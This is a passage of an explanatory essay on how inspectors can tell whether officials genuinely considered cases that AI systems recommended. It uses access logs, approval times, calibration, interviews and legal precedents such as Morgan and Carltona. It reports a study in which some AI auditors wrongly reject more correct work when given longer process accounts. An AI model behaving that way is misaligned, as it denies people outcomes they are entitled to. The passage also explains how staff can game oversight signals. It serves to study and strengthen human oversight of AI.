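Other AI tools may leave fewer records. Microsoft logs interactions with other companies' AI applications only if the customer turns on a separately billed service. An agent that controlled the caseworker's own browser might be even harder to detect, because the server would receive much the same requests as if the caseworker were clicking. The network address in a log entry might not help, because it sometimes belongs to an application acting for the user and not to the user's device, according to Microsoft's *Audit log detailed properties*.

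### The foreclosure affidavits

Before AI assistants, American mortgage companies had people sign documents they had not read. Jeffrey Stephan led a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage that prepared papers for foreclosures, in which a lender takes a home after the borrower falls behind on payments. The papers included affidavits that courts used to decide cases without a trial, and Stephan knew that judges relied on them.

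In Mother Jones' *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, a transcript of his sworn testimony from June 2010, Stephan explains how this worked. Outside lawyers prepared each affidavit, including the figures, and Stephan's team printed it and added his name. He compared the borrower's name and the main amounts with GMAC's computer system, signed, and handed the affidavit back to be notarized, although he never appeared before the notary. He did not read every paragraph, check whether the supporting exhibits were attached, or inspect any that were. He did not know what an affidavit contained apart from the figures, the borrower's name and his authority to sign.

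He said that the team brought him about 400 documents a day and that a summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours. Other documents may have been quicker, but his two estimates are hard to reconcile unless these affidavits were a small share of the 400.

If Stephan checked the figures for every affidavit, as he testified, GMAC's system could have logged him opening every borrower's record. An inspector who looked only for missing entries might then have cleared him, even though Stephan had sworn to paragraphs he had not read and exhibits he had not looked at. To detect this, the inspector would have needed a log that recorded access to the loan balance separately from access to the rest of the evidence. Similarly, in the benefits office, an entry for an applicant's main record is weak evidence that the caseworker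 opened the attached medical report.

Lawyers exposed the practice by questioning people under oath. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that depositions like Stephan's provided much of the evidence that led to a joint investigation by the attorneys general of all 50 states. Stephan kept no log of what he signed. The notaries kept logs, but the certifications they logged were ones he had not attended.

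Stephan had given similar testimony in Florida six months earlier. Musings of a Passing Stranger (2010) quotes the Maine court, which found it particularly troubling that GMAC's "high-volume and careless approach to affidavit signing" had been exposed before. An inspector should therefore search old court cases and complaints as well as current logs.

In his defence, Stephan said that he checked the figures every time, relied on the lawyers for accuracy, and followed company policy. His pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and he had never received quality assurance training. GMAC called the problem a "procedural error" that had nothing to do with accuracy, in a statement reprinted in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010).

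Even if GMAC was right that most of the borrowers owed the money, that does not answer the complaint, because the courts had accepted the affidavits as the word of someone who knew the facts. A refusal from the benefits office could likewise be correct even though no caseworker had considered it.

The ABA Journal slightly overstated Stephan's admission when it reported that he "never read the paperwork", because he had read the numbers. An inspector should record which parts of a file someone looked at, since checking one decisive figure is more of a review than checking nothing.

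### BF Borgers and the reviews that never happened

GMAC had few records of what Stephan did. The American audit firm BF Borgers had plenty of records, but many of them were false.

Auditors check companies' accounts for investors and document the checks in files called workpapers. A second accountant, the engagement quality reviewer, has to review the work before the firm issues its report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) found that staff at the audit firm BF Borgers had copied workpapers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The workpapers described planning meetings that never took place and falsely recorded that the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, and a quality reviewer had approved the work.

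Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that Borgers gave one staff member several usernames, and that this person signed off each workpaper as the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer within seconds.

Someone who checked only whether the required approvals existed would have passed these files. Comparing this year's workpapers with last year's would have exposed them, because only the dates had changed. So would comparing the times of the three approvals, since three people are unlikely to review the same document one after another in a few seconds. An inspector could also check the meetings against calendars, travel records or emails, which the person who wrote the false workpaper may not have thought to alter.

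The firm's workload was another warning sign. The NZ Herald reported that BF Borgers had 50 staff, ten of them certified public accountants, and that Borgers himself had signed more than 140 audit opinions in the previous year, far more than any other accountant in the United States. The regulator that inspects audit firms had found deficiencies in every one of the firm's audits it inspected.

Borgers and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, so they never had to give a detailed defence in court. They paid $14 million between them and accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC.

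The case also shows a weakness in access logs, because one person using three people's passwords can look like three careful reviewers. The inspector should ask who knew each password and look for accounts that are always active together or that approve cases while their owners are on holiday.

### Relying on someone else's reading

Careful people can leave a document unopened. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, studied logs from 9,775 follow-up visits to 21 eye doctors at a teaching hospital in Oregon. In 51.6% of the visits, the doctor did not open any notes from the patient's earlier visits to the eye clinic. The researchers counted anything opened from three days before the visit until three days after staff closed its record, which leaves few doctors who could have read the notes outside that period.

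The doctors were still examining and treating these patients. Chen and colleagues say the figure does not imply inadequate care and offer several explanations. Doctors often use templates that automatically copy facts from the patient's record into the new note. The logs may also miss summary screens, and don't cover separate medical imaging systems. At this clinic, technicians usually read the record first and started the new note, which the doctor then edited. Technicians alone opened 38.9% of the notes that anyone reviewed, while doctors alone opened 20.1%.

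People relied on this kind of delegated reading long before AI. One drawback, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that if technicians see information that doctors do not, the technicians' choices about what to include probably affect the doctors' decisions.

An inspector who finds an unopened attachment should therefore ask whether the caseworker had a summary of it and, if so, who wrote it and what it was based on. The two officials who cancelled the humanities grants had only short descriptions of the projects, which were no substitute for the applications. By contrast, a colleague who read the whole medical report and noted that the applicant cannot stand for more than ten minutes gave the caseworker evidence to weigh. The colleague's access entry would help confirm that they had opened the report.

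If an AI wrote the summary, the inspector can check whether the AI had access to the report. Copilot's records include failed attempts to open a file and cases where a policy blocked access. An AI that couldn't open the report could still write a fluent summary of the other documents, and the caseworker might not notice that the most important one was missing.

It also matters whether the AI that wrote the summary recommended the outcome. If the benefits office's system overlooked a doctor's letter when it recommended a refusal, its summary might well leave the letter out too. A summary from a colleague who had not seen the recommendation would be a better check.

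Finally, the inspector should find out whether anyone compares the summaries with the originals. At the 0.3% rate that Open Rights Group found in the UK asylum system, an office with 1,000 summaries would check three. If 5% of the summaries left out a fact that could change the decision, three random checks would have an 86% chance (0.95³) of including none of those summaries. With 100 random checks, that chance would fall to 0.6%.

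Random checks on this scale could show that the summaries are generally reliable, but not that a particular summary was right. General reliability would make it more reasonable for caseworkers to depend on the summaries. If a refusal is disputed, the inspector can read the original and look for anything the summary omitted that might have changed the outcome. How far the law lets an official rely on someone else's reading is a separate question.

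### How much an unopened attachment adds

Suppose, as before, that 200 of the month's 1,000 refusals were nominal sign-offs, and that all 1,000 had an attachment. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the caseworker's account never opened the attachment in 90% of the nominal sign-offs and 30% of the genuine decisions. That 30% would include cases where the caseworker used a summary, read a paper copy or had already found a fact that settled the case.

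The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. The inspector would find 420 refusals with unopened attachments, of which 180 would be nominal sign-offs and 240 genuine decisions. The chance that any one of them was nominal would be 43%, about twice the base rate, but an accusation would still be wrong more often than right.

The inspector could then set aside the refusals where someone had supplied a reliable summary or a printout, and those where nothing in the attachment could have changed the answer. If that left 150 nominal sign-offs and 24 genuine decisions, the chance that a remaining refusal was a nominal sign-off would rise to 86%. Most of the improvement comes from learning how the office works and what the attachments contain, which the access log can't show.

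Automatic entries can hide unopened attachments without making a missing entry any stronger or weaker as evidence. Suppose prefetching or an AI assistant adds a false "opened" entry to a random half of the unopened attachments. The inspector would then find only 210 attachments without an entry, 90 from nominal sign-offs and 120 from genuine decisions. The chance that a refusal with no entry was nominal would still be 43%.

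The false entries would make refusals with an "opened" entry much less reassuring, because the nominal share would rise from about 3% (20 of 580) to about 14% (110 of 790). In an office where software opens many files, a missing entry is therefore still worth following up, but the office can't clear a caseworker just by producing an entry.

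## Can several weak signs add up to a reliable finding?

Most of the signs in the previous sections leave a lot of doubt on their own. But an inspector will often have several of them for the same refusal, and together they can make a much stronger case, unless they all have the same innocent cause.

### Multiplying the ratios

To apply the odds rule from the first section to several signs, the inspector multiplies the prior odds by each sign's likelihood ratio in turn.

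Suppose, as before, that 200 of the benefits office's 1,000 refusals were nominal sign-offs, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. One refusal has AI text in its memo, with a ratio of 1.46, and a very fast approval, with a ratio of 8. Both ratios are invented. The posterior odds are:

1/4 × 1.46 × 8 = 2.92

Together, the AI text and the fast approval give a probability of about 75% that the refusal was a nominal sign-off. The AI text alone would have given 27%, and the fast approval alone 67%.

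Counting cases gives the same answer. The speed ratio would be 8 if 40% of nominal sign-offs and 5% of genuine decisions were that fast. Both signs would then appear in 76 nominal sign-offs (200 × 95% × 40%) and 26 genuine decisions (800 × 65% × 5%), so about 75% of the 102 cases with both signs would be nominal sign-offs.

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, points out that many weak pieces of evidence deserve much more weight together than any one of them alone. Having several also offers some protection if one is false, for example because a clock recorded the wrong time.

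However, according to *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (2013), the multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent of each other among nominal sign-offs and also among genuine decisions. For example, among cases that a caseworker did consider, a fast approval should not change the chance of finding AI text in the memo.

### When the signs share a cause

Courts have made serious mistakes by ignoring this condition. The *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society, 2019) describes the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering two of her sons. An expert witness put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring would be correct only if the deaths were independent, but genetic or environmental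 factors could have affected both children. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2003, after it emerged that the defence had never received medical reports suggesting that the second son died of natural causes.

A busy week in an office could have a similar effect. Caseworkers who still consider every case may both read faster and use template reasons to save time, much as the peer reviewers mentioned earlier used more AI text close to their deadline.

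Suppose template reasons appear in 60% of nominal sign-offs and 20% of genuine decisions, a ratio of 3. Multiplying this by the speed ratio of 8 gives 24, and an 86% probability that a refusal with both signs was a nominal sign-off. But if most of the fast approvals came from one busy week, three-quarters of them might have template reasons whether or not anyone considered the case. Then 60 of the 80 fast nominal sign-offs would have template reasons, as would 30 of the 40 fast genuine decisions. The true probability would be 60 out of 90, or 67%, the same as for fast approval alone.

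To avoid counting the same cause twice, the inspector can treat the two signs as one. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, gives the formula:

joint ratio = chance of both signs given nominal sign-off ÷ chance of both signs given genuine judgment

Here that is 30% ÷ 3.75%, or 8. The inspector could also compare each refusal only with others from the same week, which would remove much of the effect of workload.

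Some signs are stronger evidence together than multiplying their separate strengths suggests, because each rules out the innocent explanation for the other. A caseworker may approve a refusal quickly because they read the file on an earlier day, but the access log should then show that they opened it. If it shows no earlier visit, and the inspector has ruled out paper copies and summaries, that explanation fails. An inspector should therefore look for signs with different innocent explanations rather than collect as many signs as possible.

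### One decision, one reviewer, one office

An applicant who challenges a refusal needs a finding about that one refusal. Such findings are usually the hardest to make, because the inspector has only a few recorded acts to examine and any of them could have an unusual explanation.

A finding about a reviewer can draw on hundreds of cases. Suppose a caseworker who considers every case approves 5% of them very fast. Such a caseworker would be very unlikely to make 35 fast approvals out of 100, as long as the cases were independent. The cases might not be independent, because the caseworker may handle all the shortest files or have worked through one very bad week.

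Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, spent years in prison after a court overlooked differences like these. She received a life sentence in 2003, partly because deaths and resuscitations had coincided with her shifts. According to the Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society, an expert put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 324 million. The expert had combined probabilities incorrectly, used wrong data about her shifts, and assumed that incidents were equally likely at any time of day or year. Statisticians who allowed for natural variation put the probability at 1 in 26. An appeals court acquitted her in 2010.

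Even a correct figure of 1 in 26 is less striking when an inspector has checked everyone's records. In an office of 52 conscientious caseworkers, about two would have a record that unusual by chance.

For a whole office, the inspector can estimate how many refusals were nominal without knowing which ones. The usual formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In terms of false positives, it is:

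share that were nominal = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of nominal sign-offs that the test flags. In the example, 12% of all refusals were very fast, the detection rate was 40% and the false-positive rate was 5%. The estimated share of refusals that were nominal sign-offs is therefore (12% − 5%) ÷ (40% − 5%), or 20%. An inspector looking at the whole office can estimate this base rate instead of assuming it, as the inspector looking at one refusal had to.

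The evidence is strongest for the office as a whole because chance matters less as the number of cases grows. With 1,000 refusals and known error rates, chance would typically shift the estimate by up to about six percentage points either way. With 10,000 refusals, that falls to about two. But collecting more cases doesn't change the probability for a single fast approval, which still has a 67% chance of being nominal. The inspector can also check an office-wide finding against records that apply to everyone, such as targets and total working hours.

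Examining more refusals does not correct a mistake about the error rates. If 8% of genuine decisions were very fast, rather than the assumed 5%, the estimate would fall from 20% to 12.5%, and if 12% were, it would fall to zero.

The estimate is also very unstable when a sign barely separates the two groups, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. Suppose AI text appeared in 95% of memos for nominal sign-offs and 90% of memos for genuine decisions. The inspector would divide by the difference between these rates, 5 percentage points, so an error of one point in the share of memos flagged would move the estimate by 20 points.

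An inspector might therefore be fairly confident that about 200 refusals in an office were nominal, but unable to tell a particular applicant that theirs was one of them.

### Screening thousands of decisions

False alarms become a bigger problem when an inspector screens many decisions and few of them are nominal. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example from US security agencies. Suppose 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators, and a polygraph test catches 16 of them. Even if the test were more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, so only about 1% of those who failed would be violators.

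The same thing would happen with the two signs at the start of this section. Both appear together in 38% of nominal sign-offs and 3.25% of genuine decisions. In an office where 100 of 10,000 refusals were nominal, the pair would flag 38 nominal sign-offs and about 322 genuine decisions. About 11% of the flagged refusals would be nominal, compared with 75% when the base rate was 20%.

If nominal sign-offs are even rarer, the office-wide estimate also fails. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used AI to search police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that when about one record in 1,000 is a real case, false positives will outnumber real cases and make the corrected count meaningless unless the test is nearly perfect.

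The National Research Council recommends using a positive polygraph result only to trigger further investigation. It compares this to cancer screening, where a cheap test selects people for a more accurate and expensive one. In the office with 10,000 refusals, rechecking every refusal at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, but rechecking only the 360 flagged ones would take 120 hours.

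The signs flag only 38 of the 100 nominal sign-offs, so most would still go undetected. The council found that security officials widely believed passing a polygraph "cleared" someone, and it called this belief dangerous. An inspector's dashboard could create the same false confidence. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that missed most of the defects in other AI systems' work, concludes that a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of how common defects are. An inspector should therefore also recheck a random sample of unflagged refusals.

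### Where the ratios should come from

All of these calculations depend on likelihood ratios. An inspector can measure those only in cases where the truth is known, a process called calibration.

Chicago's public schools checked the reliability of a similar set of weak signs in 2002. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how some teachers were changing pupils' answers on multiple-choice tests. The researchers had devised four measures of suspicious answers, such as identical blocks of answers across a class, and combined them with unusual rises in scores. The schools then retested 117 classrooms, including some the researchers did not suspect, under close supervision.

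| Classrooms | Average change on the retest (points) |
|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains (reading) | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains (reading) | −8.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers (reading) | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | −2.3 |

A typical pupil gained about 15 points in a year, so the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress within weeks. The other classes with large gains kept them, which suggests that the signs could separate cheating from good teaching.

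The retests also showed that the researchers were wrong to weight all four measures equally. Identical blocks of answers were a fairly weak predictor of a fall in scores, even though they look damning. The best predictor was a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. An inspector could likewise give too much weight to identical refusal letters because they look bad.

An office can't recreate a caseworker's past thinking, but it can collect new cases. An inspector could sit with caseworkers for several weeks, with their agreement, and note which cases they considered. Comparing those notes with the approval times and access logs would give a reasonable estimate of how often genuine decisions set off each sign. The inspector would learn much less about nominal sign-offs, because few people rubber-stamp cases while being watched. Planted errors could help fill that gap. *Agent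 Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends combining records such as approval times and rejection rates with tests of whether reviewers catch wrong proposals.

No published study appears to have calibrated these signs on officials who approve AI recommendations, so an inspector has no measured ratios to use. More broadly, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers and practitioners still struggle to evaluate whether human oversight works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a leading oversight framework offers no empirical validation of a universal test.

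The closest study is *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In a laboratory, the researchers recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers measured reliance by how far the errors affected the participants' answers.

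In the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times, sometimes edited what they had pasted, and were more likely to begin by reading the task carefully. But in the ranking task, some heavy users paused for a long time, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its wrong answer. A long pause in an approval log could likewise end with the signer deferring to the AI.

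A benefits office can't take its ratios from these results, because the participants were recruited from two universities and had no legal duty to decide anything, and because few offices record every click. Only 18 of the 154 patterns the software found were reliably linked to high or low reliance, which is a good reason not to trust a sign just because it sounds plausible.

Calibration also takes a lot of cases. Suppose an inspector observes 40 genuine decisions and two of them are very fast. The false-positive rate appears to be 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Even if the inspector knew that 40% of nominal sign-offs were that fast, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 66. If 20% of all sign-offs were nominal, the chance that a fast one was nominal could then be anywhere from 37% to 94%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*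 (2026) similarly found that 48 calibration cases per group were too few for a precise correction in AI evaluations. The cases also have to resemble the ones under inspection, so ratios from housing claims may not work for disability claims.

### When the inspector is an AI

An AI could read far more records than a person, but it needs calibration too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how five language models audit another AI's work. They call the 19 tasks "compliance-style", but the models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and excerpts from Yelp reviews, not real compliance records. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and the evidence of any mistake was always visible.

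The researchers varied the procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. Each recommendation came with no trace, a short summary, a detailed walk-through of each requirement, or a still longer version in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked one requirement. The researchers analysed 4,551 judgments.

The auditors caught at least 99% of the errors on average at every level of detail, despite confident accounts of careful checking. However, the longer traces made some models reject more correct work.

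| Auditor | Correct work rejected, no trace | Correct work rejected, longest trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% |

Across all five models, false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. A rejection therefore became weaker evidence of an error, as its likelihood ratio fell from about 2.5 to 1.7. For Qwen with the longest trace, the ratio was barely above 1. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify its false alarms, averaging 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 95 when it rightly accepted it.

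In about 60% of the false alarms in these tests, the models' responses included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, that complaint disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. But false alarms still rose with longer traces in the three models other than Claude.

An AI inspector that behaved like those three might be harshest on the offices that keep the fullest records. A caseworker who wrote a paragraph on how they had checked the payslips would give the AI more claims to doubt than one who wrote "reviewed". Before relying on an AI inspector, someone should test it on files known to contain genuine decisions, with both long and short notes, and count its false alarms. Every document should carry the name of its case. It may also help to have the AI compare the payslips with the decision before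 it sees the caseworker's account.

The Claude models were much steadier. All five are older than the best models available now, so a current model may well do better. The experiment also tested whether AI auditors could find errors in an answer, and such errors are easier to verify than whether a person thought about a case.

Asking the same AI several times would not provide several independent signs. Different AIs might help, but they should not see one another's answers first. The National Research Council makes this point about polygraph examiners, who would agree more often but probably be less accurate if they saw earlier verdicts.

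### Asking the person who signed

An inspector can test a suspicion by asking the caseworker to explain the case. The inspector should ask about details that are in the file but not in the AI's summary or the refusal letter, such as which document settled the matter. The inspector should ask before showing the caseworker the file, and soon after the decision, because someone who handles 50 cases a day will forget many that they considered properly.

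Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of caseworkers who signed nominally could not answer in the interview, compared with 20% of those who had weighed the case. Among the 102 refusals with AI text and a very fast approval, caseworkers would be unable to answer for about 53 nominal sign-offs and five genuine decisions. For those refusals, the probability that the sign-off was nominal would rise from 75% to about 91%. If people also remember less from a busy week, the interview would partly repeat the evidence of the fast approval, and the true probability would be lower.

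A fluent explanation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can justify choices they never made. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask someone to choose between two pictures, secretly swap them, and ask the person to explain the choice. In the first study, participants pointed out the swap only 13% of the time, and many gave reasons for preferring the picture they had rejected.

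Psychologists long took this to mean that people had not noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64 people while measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened after swaps even when they said nothing, and they often admitted afterwards that they had noticed. This gives an interviewer a different problem, because a caseworker may realise that a decision isn't really theirs and defend it anyway.

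The inspector could include a few refusals that the caseworker never handled. If the caseworker explains those just as convincingly, their other explanations are weak evidence that they made the decisions. This involves some deception, so the office should agree to it beforehand and tell the caseworker afterwards.

Forgetting a memo's wording is not good evidence either. In an experiment described in PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*, 83% of ChatGPT users could not accurately quote the essays they had just written, compared with 11% of those who wrote without it. The experiment was small, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists warned against reading too much into it. A caseworker could also forget a chatbot's sentences and still remember why they refused the claim.

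Before the interview, the inspector should write down which answers would suggest that the sign-off was nominal and which would suggest that it wasn't. Reviewers of the de Berk case blamed "tunnel vision", meaning that investigators looked for evidence against her and neglected other explanations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises deciding in advance what would show that a person was in control. Its author's own approval queue failed this test. It would also help if the interviewer didn't know which refusals the software had flagged, and asked about some that it hadn't.

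### Once staff know the signs

Signs like these tend to weaken once managers use them to judge staff. Suppose caseworkers learn that very fast approvals attract attention, and those who don't read the files start to wait before clicking. If the share of nominal sign-offs that are very fast falls from 40% to 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2. If the share falls to 5%, a very fast approval is no longer evidence that the sign-off was nominal.

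Test scores are a useful measure of what pupils have learned, but in Chicago they became less reliable once schools and pupils faced penalties for low scores. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, they add that cheating was more common in low-achieving schools at risk of probation. It also increased in the affected grades when the city stopped letting failing pupils move up with their classmates.

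Research has found that incentives with sharp cut-offs are especially likely to distort behaviour. A rule that every approval must take at least 60 seconds would probably produce many approvals that take just over 60 seconds. A minimum override rate could be worse, because caseworkers might change correct decisions to meet it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers.

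An inspector can tell staff about the checks without revealing the exact thresholds. The National Research Council thought that some uncertainty about the threshold would probably make polygraph screening a better deterrent. The inspector can also change which signs to use from time to time and rely more on those that are hard to fake, such as whether staff catch realistic planted errors. These tests are useful even if they are the only reason a caseworker reads every file.

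## Where should the line between AI help and AI decision fall?

An inspector and a manager could agree on everything that happened in an office and still disagree about whether the AI made the decisions, because they could draw the line in different places. Under an authorship line, the decision belongs to whoever wrote the reasons. Under a power line, it belongs to whoever could have changed the outcome, and under a weighing line, to whoever considered the case and reached a conclusion. Under a difference line, a decision counts as human only if the outcome would have been different had the AI's output taken effect without review.

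These lines give different answers in five ordinary cases:

- An executive decides to close a warehouse and has an AI write the memo explaining why.
- A manager studies an AI's recommendation, checks it against the file and adopts it.
- An AI ranks 500 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and rejects the rest.
- Benefits staff write a rule, and an AI applies it to 1,000 files.
- A board adopts a paper that an AI drafted for the board's staff.

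| Case | Who wrote the reasons? | Who could change the outcome? | Did a person weigh it? | Did the person make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | AI | Executive | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | AI | Manager | Yes | No |
| Recruiter | Perhaps nobody | Recruiter | Only for the top 20 | Only for the top 20, if at all |
| Rule | Staff | Staff | The rule, but not the files | Yes for the rule, no for each file |
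| Board | AI | Board | The paper, but perhaps not the alternatives | Unclear |

Authorship is often the easiest of these to check, but it is a poor guide to who made a decision. Relying on it would mean attributing the warehouse closure to an AI that only worded the memo. It also can't be used to determine who rejected the 480 applicants, since the recruiter may have done so without anyone writing a reason.

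If the line depends on who had the power to change the outcome, a person made the decision in all five cases. This test can't distinguish the manager who studied the recommendation from the one who approved it without reading it. Power is still necessary, because someone who studies a case but can't change the outcome hasn't decided it.

It makes more sense to ask whether a reviewer would have changed a recommendation if the file had called for it than whether she did change it. Planted errors can test this. The difference line, which credits her only with the recommendations she changed, has more appeal because a reviewer who never changes anything seems to add nothing, but it treats the same work differently. Suppose a manager studies 100 recommendations, agrees with 97 and changes three. By the difference line, she made three decisions and the AI made 97, although she did the same work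 on each. If the AI improves and leaves her nothing to correct next year, she will be credited with no decisions, even if she does the same work again.

Under the working definition, a person made the decision if they considered the case and could have changed the outcome. The executive and the manager therefore made their own decisions. The recruiter made the decisions on 20 applicants, and the AI effectively rejected the other 480. The rule and the board paper are harder to classify.

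### Rules and board papers

Nobody weighed the 1,000 files individually, so a strict reading of the working definition would attribute all those decisions to the AI. That seems wrong if the rule is "refuse anyone with savings over £10,000", because staff settled those cases when they wrote the rule and the AI only had to read bank statements. But if the rule is "refuse anyone who missed an appointment without good reason", the AI has to judge what counts as a good reason, so it seems right to attribute the decisions to it.

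An inspector can ask whether someone with the rule and the file, but without the AI, could work out the outcome. Suppose the outcome depends on the savings limit in 930 of the files and on excuses in the other 70. Staff effectively decided the 930 because the outcome followed from their rule. The AI decided the other 70 unless someone reviewed them. If the AI misread a statement and refused someone with £1,000, staff didn't decide that case, because the claim would have succeeded under their rule.

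A human chose the rule that rejected everyone outside the top 20, but nobody could apply it without the AI, because it didn't specify what makes a good applicant. By contrast, a recruiter who told the AI to reject anyone without a driving licence would have decided those cases. The officials who asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related "at all to DEI" never defined DEI, so they were closer to the recruiter who used the ranking.

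Suppose the board's paper offers three ways to save money: closing the north, south or east office. The board debates for an hour and closes the south office. It weighed the paper, but may never have considered keeping all three offices and saving money elsewhere. benjosaur argues in *Does the human still make the decision?* that automating the steps that lead to such a paper takes away part of the final decision, because different findings might have led to a different narrative and a different range of reasonable options. Automating a step that involves no value judgment, such as forwarding a report to the right inbox, arguably takes nothing away.

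Human staff also narrow a board's options, so the fact that an AI drafted them doesn't show that it decided anything. The inspector should find out whether any person chose the options. If the prompts show that staff gave the AI the three closures, staff decided what the board would consider. If the AI came up with them and nobody considered alternatives, the AI arguably made the decision to close an office, and the board only chose which one.

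### Officials have always signed other people's work

A serious objection is that officials have always signed their subordinates' work. Few people would call a minister's signature a fraud because civil servants researched and wrote the document, so it may seem unfair to object when an AI does the same work.

American courts considered a similar question after the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates in 1933 for agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that he had not read or heard any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. In his order, he had claimed "careful consideration of the entire record". In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such statements were not conclusive and sent the case back so that the lower court could examine the allegation.

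The U.S. Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could gather, sift and analyse evidence, but the officer who made the findings had to consider and appraise it. The Secretary had allegedly made the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or argument. An assistant secretary had heard the oral argument, and if he had also made the order, the court would have faced only a question about delegation.

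The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938, after the Secretary had testified. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony, which would take roughly 175 hours to read at 250 words a page and an ordinary reading speed. The Secretary had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He had also read the agents' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home, discussed the case with officials, changed a few rates in the 180 findings they had written, and signed the findings. The Court assumed he understood the evidence well enough, but it struck down the order because the officials who wrote the findings had also argued the government's side, and the agents had no chance to respond to the findings before he signed them.

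The Secretary later set rates for the disputed period again, and a lower court let the agents question him about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lower court should not have allowed those questions. It reasoned that examining a judge in that way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility" and that officials deserved the same respect.

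Under these rulings, officials must consider the evidence, but courts have little opportunity to check whether they did. Reading an access log is less intrusive than cross-examining a cabinet member, but it is still an attempt to learn how an official reached a decision. An American agency might well cite the 1941 ruling, then, to justify refusing to cooperate with an inspector.

British law is less strict about who must consider a decision. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), factory owners challenged a wartime requisition because an official had signed the order instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene said that ministers had far too many functions to perform them all personally, and that an official's decision "is, of course, the decision of the minister". He said the minister would have to answer to Parliament for it, including for giving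 important work to someone too junior.

The Carltona principle has limits. In *R v Immigration Appeal Tribunal, ex parte Oladehinde*, a judge described it as normally letting "responsible officials" use a minister's powers, unless a statute provides otherwise. The two officials in that case had 24 and 22 years' experience. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have personally considered the 1973 order detaining the Northern Irish politician Gerry Adams, partly because the consequences were so serious. Several former ministers and judges criticised that ruling, but it shows that the law can require a particular person's judgment.

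Neither line of cases helps an office where nobody considered the files. In *Carltona*, a responsible official made the decision that the law attributed to the minister, and in the Kansas City case, the Secretary's staff had gone through the evidence that he read only in part. The working definition already allows for this, since the person who weighs a case need not be the person who signs. But if the subordinate is an AI, there may be no person who weighed the case.

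*Carltona* also settles whose decision it is in law, but not who did the thinking. Parliament could extend the principle to AI and make ministers answer for every output. We would then know whom to blame, but it would still be false for a minister to claim that a person had considered each case.

Unlike many people who approve an AI's work, the Secretary could also test his staff's findings against the briefs of the agents, who wanted a different result. A caseworker who reads only the AI's summary has no such check. The applicant's own letter could provide one, so an inspector might care more about whether the caseworker opened it than about how many other pages they read.

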